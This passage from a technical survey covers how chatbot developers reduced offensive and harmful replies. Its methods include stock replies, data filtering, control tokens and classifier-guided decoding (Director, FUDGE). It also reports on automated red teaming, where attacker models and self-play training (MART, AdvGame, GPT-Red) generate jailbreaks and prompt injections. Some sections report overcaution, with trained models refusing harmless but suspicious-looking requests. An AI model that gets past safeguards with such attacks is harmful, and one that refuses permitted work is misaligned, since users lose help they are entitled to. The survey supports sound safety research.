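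For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the researchers started from BST 2.7B and added stock replies only during fine-tuning. A weight controls how often training draws an example with a stock reply. The last column below is calculated from the other two, assuming that the classifier never flags a stock reply.

| Weight on stock replies | Stock replies to Reddit conversations | Flagged, of all replies | Flagged, of the remaining replies |
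|---|---|---|---|
| None (BST 2.7B) | – | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.3 | 12.6% | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 29.3% | 3.3% | 4.7% |
| 1.0 | 49.1% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| 1.5 | 66.1% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

Much of the improvement comes from the chatbot changing the subject instead of answering. At the weight the team chose, 1.5, it did this in two thirds of Reddit conversations, although filtering by utterance had found something offensive in only about 30% of the Reddit examples. The replies it did write also became less offensive, partly because the stock replies presumably replaced answers to the most hostile messages.

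None of this affected the measures of quality. F1 stayed between 0.186 and 0.188 at every weight, because the test used ConvAI2, where even the most cautious version changed the subject only 0.2% of the time. Human judges found the chosen version about as engaging as BST 2.7B (46% to 54%, not a significant difference), but it never changed the subject in the friendly chats used for this comparison. The experiment did not test how people would like a chatbot that changes the subject in response to two thirds of what they say on Reddit.

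### Ordinary Reddit conversations and deliberate provocation

The team also trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model from scratch with stock replies in its pre-training data. The automatic test flagged only 0.1% of its replies to Reddit conversations, but 97.2% of all its replies were offers to change the subject. In 2,000 conversations it wrote only about 56 other replies, too few to say much about how it converses.

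The human test on the BAD conversations gave a very different picture.

| Version of BST 2.7B | Flagged replies to Reddit | Stock replies to Reddit | OK rate under provocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 10.0% | – | 55.0% |
| Stock replies from scratch | 0.1% | 97.2% | 68.3% |
| Stock replies in fine-tuning | 0.9% | 66.1% | 75.6% |
| Stock replies in fine-tuning, second classifier | 1.6% | 53.2% | 78.3% |

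The three baked-in models rank in opposite order on the two tests. The differences between their OK rates are small enough to be due to chance, but the automatic test did not predict which model would best withstand provocation.

The from-scratch model may have learned to recognise Reddit more than to recognise abuse. It changed the subject in all but 2.8% of Reddit conversations, but in only 0.4% of those from ConvAI2, which crowdworkers had written. Crowdworkers also wrote the provocations for the human test, where at least 31.7% of the model's replies did not change the subject. That minimum assumes judges rated an offer to discuss a harmless topic as safe, as they presumably would.

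The automatic test also gave these models an advantage. Xu and colleagues avoided using it on two-stage models, reasoning that it would mostly measure how similar two classifiers were. A weaker form of that objection applies here because the classifier that chose which replies to replace was trained on largely the same data as the one that scored the results.

Baking in safety was still a large improvement on doing nothing. When a user in the test wrote that women belong in the home, BST 2.7B generated a reply that agreed, while the fine-tuned model generated an offer to talk about Piccadilly Circus. But using the same classifier as a guard in a two-stage model gave an OK rate of 87.2%, against 75.6% for baking it in, a difference of 21 replies out of 180 that chance alone would produce in about one in 200 tests. With the second classifier, which was also trained on automatically labelled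 conversations, the difference was only 10 replies (83.9% for the guard against 78.3%), which could be due to chance.

A guard's task is easier because it can check the reply the chatbot is about to send, whereas a baked-in model must learn beforehand which messages call for a change of subject. The comparison is still even-handed, since workers had attacked all four of these systems while creating the data. The paper reports no model with the BAD-trained classifier baked in, so it is unclear how close one would have come to the 94.4% this classifier achieved as a guard.

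### Banned words and control tokens

The simplest method leaves training unchanged and blocks a list of words and phrases during beam search. The better of two general lists of offensive words reduced the share of flagged replies to Reddit conversations from 10.0% to 7.9%, and the other reduced it only to 9.1%. Most of BST 2.7B's offensive replies contained no listed word even without blocking, so the method could do little more, and the team dropped it.

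Word lists are a crude way to filter training data too. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) compares a word list with a filter that uses a language model to estimate how well a hateful sentence would fit each document. Filtering with the word list lowered the trained model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 68.0% to 62.2% and its maximum toxicity score from 0.93 to 0.88. The model-based filter lowered accuracy only to 67.5% and maximum toxicity to 0.78.

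With control tokens, developers keep the offensive examples in the training data and label them. During training, a special token after each conversation indicates whether the next reply is safe or unsafe, or what style it has, such as calm or hostile. When the chatbot is in use, the developers always supply the label they want. In a 400M model trained from scratch, the classifier flagged 16.1% of replies without a label, 6.1% with the "safe" label and 3.8% with "calm". It flagged 81.4% with "hostile", which shows that the labels worked, but also that anyone who can set them can make the chatbot abusive.

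The benefit disappeared under provocation, where the calm model had an OK rate of 60.0% and the same kind of model with no label had 62.2%. In BST 2.7B, a label meant to reduce gendered words similarly cut flagged replies on Reddit from 10.0% to 5.3% but left the OK rate nearly unchanged at 55.6%.

Adding the "safe" label to BST 2.7B only during fine-tuning reduced flagged replies from 10.0% to 8.0%, a much smaller effect than in the model trained from scratch. Later work suggests that the label was added too late. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small language models of 124 million parameters with several methods, including filtering and control tokens. Labelling every sentence throughout pre-training cut the average toxicity score of the models' text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, on a scale from 0 to 1. Introducing the labels only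 in the last tenth or the last half of training was much less effective.

### Can a model answer abuse it has never read?

Xu and colleagues doubted that filtering alone could be enough. People are unusually hostile to chatbots, and one study the paper cites found almost thirty times as much profanity in conversations with a chatbot as in conversations between people. A chatbot trained only on inoffensive text has no examples of how to respond to hostile messages, so it may copy an insult or agree with it.

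Filtering by utterance needlessly worsens the problem because it drops an example if the conversation is offensive, even when the reply is a calm objection. This removes the few demonstrations of how to answer abuse well.

The evidence for this argument was weaker than it appeared. Xu and colleagues cite *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which describes training the language model GPT-2 further on about 150,000 non-toxic documents. The model then generated less toxic text when unprompted, but some prompts could still elicit toxic text. However, GPT-2 had already learned from a large amount of web text, including abuse, before this extra training.

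The team did not run the human test with provocations on the filtered 400M models, although it did test style-controlled models of the same size. The filtered models would have been a better test of filtering than DialoGPT, which was the closest to a filtered model among those the judges saw. DialoGPT's developers had removed offensive forums from its Reddit data. Its OK rate was 52.8%, or 61.7% with a minimum reply length, similar to BST 2.7B's 55.0%. This is weak evidence against filtering, because removing whole forums leaves many offensive comments in the rest of Reddit.

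Korbak and colleagues later ran an experiment close to the missing one. Over ten rounds, another language model wrote prompts intended to make each of their models produce toxic text, with the most successful prompts serving as examples for the next round. The filtered model was significantly more robust than one trained on everything, so a model with little experience of abuse can withstand some provocation. But toxicity rose with each round for every method and showed no sign of levelling off. Filtering, unlike control tokens, also lowered accuracy on a reading task.

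### Adding toxic text on purpose

Some researchers have since argued that toxic text belongs in the training data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained language models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' responses to prompts about social groups.

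| Method applied after pre-training | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good replies | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Without further treatment, the 4chan text made the model more toxic. But every treatment worked better on the model trained with that text, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity as it generates text. Li and colleagues found that a simple classifier could detect toxicity a little more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 4chan text. They think such a model represents toxicity more separately from other things, so suppressing it does less damage.

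The comparison under weak steering is the most convincing, because the two models predicted ordinary text almost equally well. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one, which makes the 4chan model's score of 2.6 less impressive. The steered models also became more toxic again when the share of 4chan text rose above 10%.

Fine-tuning on polite conversation was the only treatment the filtered chatbots of 2020 received, so the fine-tuning row of the table applies to them. In that row, the advantage of pre-training on 4chan is under two points. The advantage is far larger for preference training, which raises the probability of the better of two replies relative to the worse one. Preference training is also the only method in the table in which the model learns from bad replies. Toxic pre-training data seems to help mainly when a later step uses what the model learned from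 it.

Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for prompts that would make the models comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the search succeeded at least 80% of the time against each model. With strong steering, it succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. The test used 200 requests, so that difference could be due to chance.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found a drawback to filtering in a different setting. They measured how often 1.7-billion-parameter models complied with harmful requests after safety training and then fine-tuning on school mathematics. A model pre-trained on only the safest text complied 43.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for one pre-trained on everything.

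Their remedy resembles baked-in safety. A language model rewrote moderately harmful web pages to explain the dangers, and turned the worst ones into dialogues where an assistant refuses a request and explains why. The rewritten pages brought compliance down to 33.6%, the refusals to 25.1%, and essays on why the material is harmful to 20.0%. A refusal with a reason is a better answer than an offer to talk about something else, such as Party City, and a language model can write one to suit each page.

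The effect of fine-tuning on mathematics also resembles the problem with the 400M baked-in model. Right after safety training, all of these models refused nearly everything. The harmless fine-tuning then nearly quadrupled compliance in the model with ordinary pre-training. Compliance rose much less with the full version of the new method, which also labels harmful passages with a special token.

### Filtering out facts

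Filtering has been more successful against dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version they then used a classifier to choose which of the later training documents to remove. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. The resulting models had much less knowledge of the subject but did as well on unrelated questions as models trained on unfiltered data.

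The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, and the models resisted this retraining better than any the team had made safe after pre-training. Safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

The same team found no consistent benefit of this sort when they tested models whose training data Maini and colleagues had filtered for harmful text in general. They suspect that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge, which appears in only a small share of training documents, but does not prevent tendencies such as toxicity, which need no special knowledge. Their conjecture fits the chatbot results, since a model can put together an insult from everyday words more easily than it can work out a laboratory procedure it has never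 read about.

Even for facts, filtering failed when the question came with a passage containing the answer, because the filtered models could use the passage. Similarly, a user's abusive message gives a chatbot the words and opinions that the filter kept out of its training data.

Developers still filter for both purposes. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pre-training relies on simple rules that remove certain web addresses and explicit profanity. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other unsuitable content from the pre-training data and then training separately for safety. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) recommends filtering out dangerous knowledge as the safer choice while safeguards added later remain easy to defeat. The effect can be modest. Constantin (2026) reports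 in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a Chinese model trained on data filtered to remove cyberattack material could exploit 81% of the software flaws in its developer's test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material.

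## Offensive replies found by another language model, 2022

Negative training needs a supply of bad replies. He and Glass wrote theirs by hand and searched for messages that would produce them, and Xu and colleagues paid people to provoke chatbots for the BAD dataset. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) used a language model to provoke the replies instead. Red teaming means deliberately searching for inputs that make a model misbehave, and a language model can do this on a larger scale than any group of crowdworkers.

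### Half a million questions

The chatbot under test was Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as BST 2.7B. A hand-written introductory text, or prompt, set up a dialogue that Gopher continued. A second copy of Gopher, with a different prompt, wrote questions like those people use to start a conversation. The chatbot answered them, and a 1.4-billion-parameter version of Gopher, fine-tuned on BAD, classified each answer as offensive or not.

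In the simplest method, the questioner received only a one-line instruction. Perez and colleagues sampled 500,000 different questions this way, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%.

The chatbot replied offensively to one in every 27 questions, so developers could train it on its own bad replies instead of starting from a list of insults as He and Glass did.

The other three methods build on the first set of questions:

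- **Examples in the prompt.** The questioner sees five earlier questions before writing a new one. The sampling strongly favours questions that drew offensive answers, so one with the highest possible score is about 22,000 times as likely to appear as one with the lowest.
- **Fine-tuning.** The questioner trains on the questions that drew offensive answers.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Starting from the fine-tuned questioner, training rewards each question according to how offensive the classifier finds the answer. A second term in the loss penalises the questioner for moving away from its starting point, and the researchers tried three strengths of this restraint.

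They compared 2,598 questions from each method with an equal number of human-written opening questions from BAD. Self-BLEU measures how much the wording of the questions overlaps, so a lower score means more variety.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Examples in the prompt | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
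| Fine-tuning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong restraint | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, medium restraint | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak restraint | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
| Paid workers (BAD) | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

When strongly restrained, reinforcement learning produced questions about as effective and varied as human-written ones. A much smaller questioner, a 7-billion-parameter Gopher, managed this without any training when given examples chosen even more strictly. It drew offensive replies to 13.4% of its questions, which had a Self-BLEU of only 33.7.

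People and models also found different failures. About three quarters of the offensive replies to the BAD questions answered a question that was itself offensive, compared with about a sixth for the simplest automatic method. A two-stage model that checks the user's message would therefore intercept most of the failures found with BAD but few of those found by the automatic method. Of the 100 phrases most closely associated with offensive replies, 37 appear nowhere in BAD.

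### Questions about being invisible

Under the weakest restraint, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". These were variations on what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The reward does not depend on variety, so once the questioner has a question that works, it gets more reward by repeating it than by trying something new.

The repetition of the word "invisible" matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the chatbot can fail, but it is a serious problem for anyone who trains on the results. Half a million questions from this version would yield about 211,000 offensive replies, more than eleven times as many as the simplest method found. But questions containing "invisible" would account for nearly half of those replies even if every other question also drew one.

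A chatbot trained against those replies could learn to behave well when asked about invisibility but change very little on other subjects. Tests using more questions from the same source would then show a large improvement, even though the chatbot might be just as vulgar as before when asked about its most embarrassing moment, another subject that drew vulgar replies. The smaller set of 18,444 failures is probably better for training.

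Because the classifier supplies the reward, the questioner may also settle on questions whose replies the classifier wrongly flags. The classifier flagged 46.3% of replies containing the word "invisibility". In one example from the paper, the chatbot chooses invisibility as its superpower because it is useful for spying on people, which is unpleasant but hardly abusive. Perez and colleagues recommend having people or other classifiers check the results when a classifier wrongly flags many replies.

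In *No Offense Taken*, Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku (2023) repeated the experiment on BlenderBot, with GPT-2 Large, a model of about 770 million parameters, as the questioner. The questioner drew offensive replies 1.67% of the time with the instruction alone and 68.91% after the most effective reinforcement learning. But the trained questioner's questions again lost variety. The same sexual word appeared in 83% of them, so they revealed little about other problems, such as racial prejudice.

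*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) reports that existing methods collapsed into producing similar attacks or failed to find effective ones, even when the reward included a bonus for novelty. The paper proposes generative flow networks, which are designed to produce each attack in proportion to its reward instead of concentrating on the best one. Models given safety training on the resulting attacks also resisted attackers trained by other reinforcement-learning methods. But Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, report that these networks are also prone to collapse, especially when the reward is unreliable, and propose a more stable version.

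### Repairs that nobody tested

Perez and colleagues suggest several ways to use the failures, such as tracing an offensive reply to its source. The chatbot often told a joke about a dyslexic man, which occurs 546 times in its training data. Developers could remove the joke from the data, but this would only help the next model they trained.

Blocking phrases while the chatbot writes requires no retraining. It works best for a phrase like "an idiot", since the classifier flagged 82.2% of the replies containing it. The classifier flagged 47.6% of the replies containing "this joke", so blocking that phrase would stop more harmless replies than offensive ones.

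A better prompt could include examples of a speaker rejecting an unpleasant premise or declining to answer. The chatbot was offensive more often about white men than about Jains or Sufi Muslims. The researchers suspect that their prompt led it to favour minority groups whose values matched those in the prompt, and they propose adding a dialogue that treats a majority and a minority group with equal respect.

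The remaining suggestion is unlikelihood training, which would lower the probability of each offensive reply to the question that produced it. The paper's closing discussion lists this as future work, alongside reinforcement learning for the chatbot and training the questioner and chatbot together. The paper reports no results for any of the repairs. It cites He and Glass as evidence that unlikelihood training reduces offensive replies, but their method minimises log p instead.

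The 18,444 failures would have been convenient for such an experiment because each includes the question and the chatbot's reply. But penalizing a whole reply would still have discouraged its harmless words. In one reply, the chatbot advises the user to "go with the flow" and then calls the user an idiot, so the penalty would discourage the advice as well as the insult. Red teaming also doesn't supply better replies, so developers need another source for those.

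### MART: imitating the good replies

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, took the better answers from the chatbot itself. At Meta, they used a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on a few thousand general instructions and answers. They trained a second copy as the attacker, using about 1,700 hand-written prompts to teach it to turn one provocation into another of the same kind.

In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts and the chatbot answered them. Two reward models scored every answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training examples for the attacker. The chatbot trained on its own answers that scored well on both measures.

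MART uses no negative training. It leaves unsafe answers out of the chatbot's training data and uses ordinary likelihood training on good answers. It also excludes curt refusals because they score low for helpfulness. One answer that correctly objected to a stereotype and then declined to help scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the chatbot did not train on it.

The table shows the share of unsafe answers before this training and after four rounds of it. The second set of prompts came from Anthropic and was not used in the training.

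| | Before | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own test prompts, reward model | 31.4% | 4.8% |
| The team's own test prompts, human judges | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's prompts, reward model | 26.7% | 6.9% |
| Anthropic's prompts, human judges | 12.1% | 4.9% |

The human ratings are more reliable than the reward model's scores, because the reward model had also selected the training answers. Human raters found that unsafe answers fell by just over half on the team's own prompts and by about 60% on Anthropic's, so the improvement carried over to prompts from elsewhere. However, those prompts were fixed in advance and not adapted to the trained chatbot.

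Ge and colleagues also tried attacks made of ungrammatical text generated by an automatic search, somewhat like the unrestricted messages in He and Glass's experiments. These attacks were the most effective at first, but lost much of their effect after one round of safety training. Training on them only modestly improved the model's replies to provocations in ordinary language.

The researchers stopped after the fourth round because only about 10% of the attacker's prompts still worked, which left too little new material. They suggest using people or other attack methods at that point. The chatbot may still have weaknesses that the attacker did not find.

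### Training the attacker and the defender together

Recent versions update both the attacker and the chatbot, usually called the defender, throughout training. They mostly concern harmful requests, such as ones for help with a crime, so a bad reply is usually one that complies.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to make the harm less obvious, and harmless requests to make them look suspicious. The defender answers them, gaining points for harmless answers and losing points for harmful ones. It also gains or loses points for refusing, depending on whether the request was really harmful, so it cannot score well by refusing everything.

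Training compares each reply's reward with the average, lowers the log-probability of replies that did worse, and raises it for those that did better. Its treatment of bad replies is close to He and Glass's method, except that the model generates the replies itself, so the penalty shrinks as such replies become rare.

The changing defender also kept the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic out of 35. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacks.

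They also prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the defender's reply to every prompt is safe. The defender can always refuse, which scores zero in the proof. If some prompt still drew a reply with a negative score, either the attacker could gain by using that prompt or the defender could gain by refusing it, so training would not be at equilibrium. "Safe" here means safe according to the reward model, and real training does not reach the equilibrium.

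On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the gains carried over to some attack methods better than others. The success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8% for attacks that repeatedly reword a request, but only from 76% to 66% for attacks that another model planned over several turns.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the attacker and defender should be separate models, since a model that can write harmful attacks is already unsafe. Their method, AdvGame, has the defender write two replies to each attack, and a judge picks the better one. For a harmful request, the judge prefers a reply that offers safe, related information. The loss is

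loss = −log σ(β · h)

where σ is the function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, β is a constant, and h measures how much training has raised the log-probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. The push on h is β · (1 − σ(β · h)), which shrinks as the gap grows. With their β of 0.1, it is 0.05 at the start and less than 0.001 once h reaches 50. Like the unlikelihood loss, this one stops pushing when it has done its work, but it depends only on the gap, so it does not guarantee that the better reply becomes more likely.

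The table gives the success rates that Paulus and colleagues measured for three fixed sets of attacks on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. WildJailbreak is the least independent test because the training requests came from another part of the same dataset. DAN contains jailbreaks that people had shared online.

| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
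| Liu and colleagues' self-play | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame, attacker that does not improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

Liu and colleagues report a better result for their own method on DAN, a drop from 39.0% to 22.2%, so the comparison depends partly on the model version or the judge.

Most of AdvGame's improvement did not require the attacker to get better. Training against an attacker that had learned only to write in the right format lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak by 53 points, and letting the attacker improve lowered it by another eight. In Liu and colleagues' self-play experiments, a learning attacker also helped, but much of the benefit came from training on attacks at all. On the 14-billion-parameter model, training on a fixed set of attacks reduced the success rate on WildJailbreak from 74.2% to 50.5%, and self-play reduced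 it to 37.2%. On DAN, the two methods gave nearly equal results.

AdvGame also reduced the success of some attacks that adapted to the trained model. The success rate of a method that rewords requests in plain language fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. A search that produces unreadable strings, which the training had not covered, fell from 61.6% to 25.3%, slightly worse than the 23.4% for self-play. On a Llama model, the attack success rate on DAN fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%, and the model answered 69.9% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, down from 98.8%.

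Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, avoided most of this overcaution on the same Qwen model. They trained the attacker and defender in turn, and rewarded the defender separately for resisting attacks and for giving helpful answers to harmless requests. With the stronger of two attackers, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell to 4.7%, and the model still answered 93.6% of the harmless requests in one test, down from 95.6% before training.

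But their attacker settled on a few ways of framing a request, and 24.0% of the DAN attacks still worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the lack of variety may explain why those attacks worked. Two methods of encouraging more varied wording did not fix the problem, since an attacker can vary its words without changing its strategy.

OpenAI has used the approach on a commercial model. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model. They used it mainly for prompt injection, which places instructions meant to hijack a model in text it reads while working, such as a web page or an email. The defender models earned rewards for resisting attacks and completing their original task. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding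 defenders with different weaknesses made it more versatile.

The team then trained GPT-5.6 on the less effective half of a set of these attacks and tested it on the more effective half and on new kinds of task. It resisted more than half of the attacks in every test, and 89% in the best case. It also resisted every valid attack from a 2025 competition, but people had written those before GPT-5.6 existed. When the automated attacker could adapt to GPT-5.6, just under 4% of its attempts succeeded. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

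## Director, a chatbot with a built-in classifier, 2022

Negative training changes how likely a chatbot is to write something, and a safety classifier checks what it has written. In guided decoding, a classifier influences the choice of each token as the chatbot writes. In June 2022, researchers at Meta AI, McGill University and the Montreal institute Mila released Director, which puts the classifier inside the chatbot's own network (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022, *DIRECTOR*). They wanted the chatbot to learn from labelled bad replies, which ordinary training cannot use, without the extra computation of running a second model.

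### Steering with a second model

The simplest way to use a classifier is reranking, which Nie and colleagues had used against contradictions. The classifier picks the best of several finished replies, so it cannot help when they are all bad.

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, brought the classifier in earlier. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a token, given that the finished text will have some desired property, is proportional to

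P(token, given the text so far) × P(property, given the text so far and the token)

The language model supplies the first factor, and a separate classifier supplies the second. Yang and Klein trained the classifier to predict the label of a whole text from its beginning, using texts cut off at every possible point.

In one test, Yang and Klein had FUDGE complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets. Given a line ending in "fear", it ended its own line with "That's pretty clear", first writing "pretty" so that "clear" would fall on the tenth syllable. It met the rules for metre, rhyme and sentence ending 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a model fine-tuned for the task and 0% for the unguided model. They note that FUDGE cannot guarantee that its output has the desired property, because the classifier makes mistakes and considers only the 200 most probable tokens at each step.

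FUDGE is slow because the classifier has to process every candidate token separately. With ten candidates per step, a 20-token reply needs 200 classifications, and beam search multiplies that by the number of partial replies it keeps.

Shuster and colleagues had reduced this computation in work on chatbots that mistake themselves for the other speaker. Their method, PACER, rescores about ten candidate tokens at a small share of the steps, such as 5%, and then reranks the finished replies. It lowered the share of replies with a mistaken identity from 6.45% to 4.27%, compared with 5.56% for reranking alone. But judges found no problems in 73.9% of PACER's replies, compared with 80.3% for reranking alone.

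### Two heads on one network

Director's decoder reads the conversation and the reply so far, and at each step summarises them as a list of 1,024 numbers. Two output layers, called heads, both use this summary, so Director doesn't need a second model.

Director's first head is the usual language-model head, with its softmax. The classifier head also gives each token a score, but it applies a sigmoid function to each score separately. This produces a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the reply is to be good if that token comes next. These estimates need not sum to one, so many tokens can have high estimates at once.

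Training alternates between ordinary conversations, which teach the language-model head to predict the next token, and texts labelled good or bad, which teach the classifier head. The joint loss is

loss = L_LM + γ · L_class

where L_LM is the likelihood loss, L_class is the classification loss and γ is a weight that the developers choose. If c is the classifier head's estimate for the next token in a labelled text, L_class adds −log c when the text is good and −log(1 − c) when it is bad.

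The second expression has the same form as the unlikelihood loss, but it lowers the classifier head's estimate for the token, not the chatbot's probability of generating it. It affects the language-model head indirectly, through the layers the two heads share.

Every token in a bad text gets the label "bad", including the harmless words, such as "you", that He and Glass had to exempt. Director can handle these words better because they also appear in good texts, and the loss is lowest when a token's estimate equals the share of good texts among those that continue in the same way. A common word should therefore keep a moderate estimate, while an insult gets a very low one.

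At each step, a labelled text trains the estimate only for the token it contains, but the chatbot uses the estimates for all tokens when it writes. Arora and colleagues therefore tried a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that pulls the estimates for all the other tokens toward 0.5.

When Director writes, it combines the two heads:

P(x) ∝ P_LM(x) · P_class(x)^γ

It then rescales the results to sum to one. The γ in this formula can differ from the one used in training. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, an insult with a language-model probability of 0.6 and a classifier estimate of 0.1, and a neutral word with a probability of 0.4 and an estimate of 0.9.

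| γ | Insult before rescaling | Neutral word before rescaling | Chance of the insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.324 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.000006 | 0.236 | 0.0025% |

At γ = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, as in FUDGE. Raising γ by one divides the odds of the insult by nine, the ratio between the two estimates. Arora and colleagues used γ = 5 for safety and γ = 1 for contradiction.

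Director needs less computation than FUDGE because its classifier head scores every candidate token at once, using a summary the network already computes. The classifier head takes about as much computation as the language-model head, which is a small part of a large network. The disadvantage is that Director scores each candidate without the network having processed it, whereas FUDGE's classifier processes the candidate as part of the text.

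### Safety and contradiction results

Arora and colleagues used a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot for most of the experiments. For the safety test, they trained the language-model head on Reddit and the classifier head on toxic Wikipedia comments, the "Build it Break it Fix it" messages and the BAD conversations. They then had the chatbot reply to other toxic Wikipedia comments.

For the contradiction test, the researchers started with a version of the model fine-tuned on polite conversations and trained its classifier head on DECODE. An automatic classifier judged the replies in both tests. The researchers also measured F1 on ConvAI2 to check how well the model handled ordinary conversation.

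| | Safe replies | F1 | Seconds per reply | Replies without contradiction | F1 | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 60.7% | 0.159 | 0.23 | 77.0% | 0.171 | 0.20 |
| Reranking | 74.6% | 0.153 | 0.25 | 87.0% | 0.171 | 0.20 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 0.154 | 1.99 | 88.0% | 0.163 | 7.35 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 0.155 | 3.73 | 91.5% | 0.177 | 7.56 |
| Director | 90.3% | 0.156 | 0.32 | 92.1% | 0.171 | 0.19 |
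| Director with the regulariser | 93.3% | 0.158 | 0.29 | 94.2% | 0.173 | 0.24 |
| Director, frozen network | 77.5% | 0.157 | 0.52 | 91.4% | 0.166 | 0.24 |

Director reduced unsafe replies from 39.3% to 9.7%, or to 6.7% with the regulariser, and F1 barely changed. It also did best with a 3-billion-parameter model, raising the share of safe replies from 56.1% to 86.2%, compared with 71.4% for PACER.

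Its lead on contradiction was much smaller. Every method helped considerably, and PACER came within a point of Director without the regulariser.

The different values of γ may explain part of this pattern. According to the paper, FUDGE multiplied the two probabilities, which corresponds to γ = 1. Director also used 1 for contradiction, but it used 5 for safety. Yang and Klein had mentioned a similar way to strengthen FUDGE's classifier, but chose not to use it because the result would no longer follow Bayes' rule. Arora and colleagues say they tried various settings for several methods, but don't specify whether they varied γ for FUDGE. If they didn't, FUDGE with a stronger classifier might have come closer to Director on safety, though it would still have been slow.

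The timings differ greatly between Director and the methods that need a second model at each step, but smaller differences are unreliable. The frozen version of Director does the same computation as the ordinary one when generating a reply, yet it took 0.52 seconds per reply in the safety test, compared with 0.32 for the ordinary version. PACER was meant to be faster than FUDGE but was slower in both tests, probably because Arora and colleagues rescored tokens at many more steps than Shuster and colleagues had suggested.

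In the frozen version, the team trained only the classifier head and left the rest of the network unchanged. This guarantees that the language-model head works exactly as before, but it removed more than 40% of the safety gain, probably because the network's summary serves to predict the next token and a single layer can extract only some of the information needed to judge safety. Training the whole network lets the summary serve both purposes. In some experiments this slightly raised the language-model head's perplexity, presumably because the two tasks compete for the same parameters.

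Director may not need a separate classifier head. Some of the same researchers retrained it for a later paper, *The CRINGE Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022), which reports safe replies 95.2% of the time and replies without contradiction 94.7% of the time. They also tried a version that computes the classifier's estimates from the language-model head's scores, using just two extra parameters. Its replies were safe 94.4% of the time and free of contradiction 92.5% of the time. In this version, training that lowers the estimate for a bad token also tends to lower the token's ordinary probability, so it is closer to unlikelihood training than the original Director is.

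Arora and colleagues compared Director directly with unlikelihood training only on repetition, where software can label the bad tokens automatically. GPT-2 repeated about 15 three-token sequences per text, and Director reduced this to 1.5. Unlikelihood training reduced it to 4.1 when it penalised tokens in existing text and to 1.1 when it penalised the model's own repetitive output. The second version is slow because the model must generate text throughout training.

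### What human judges found

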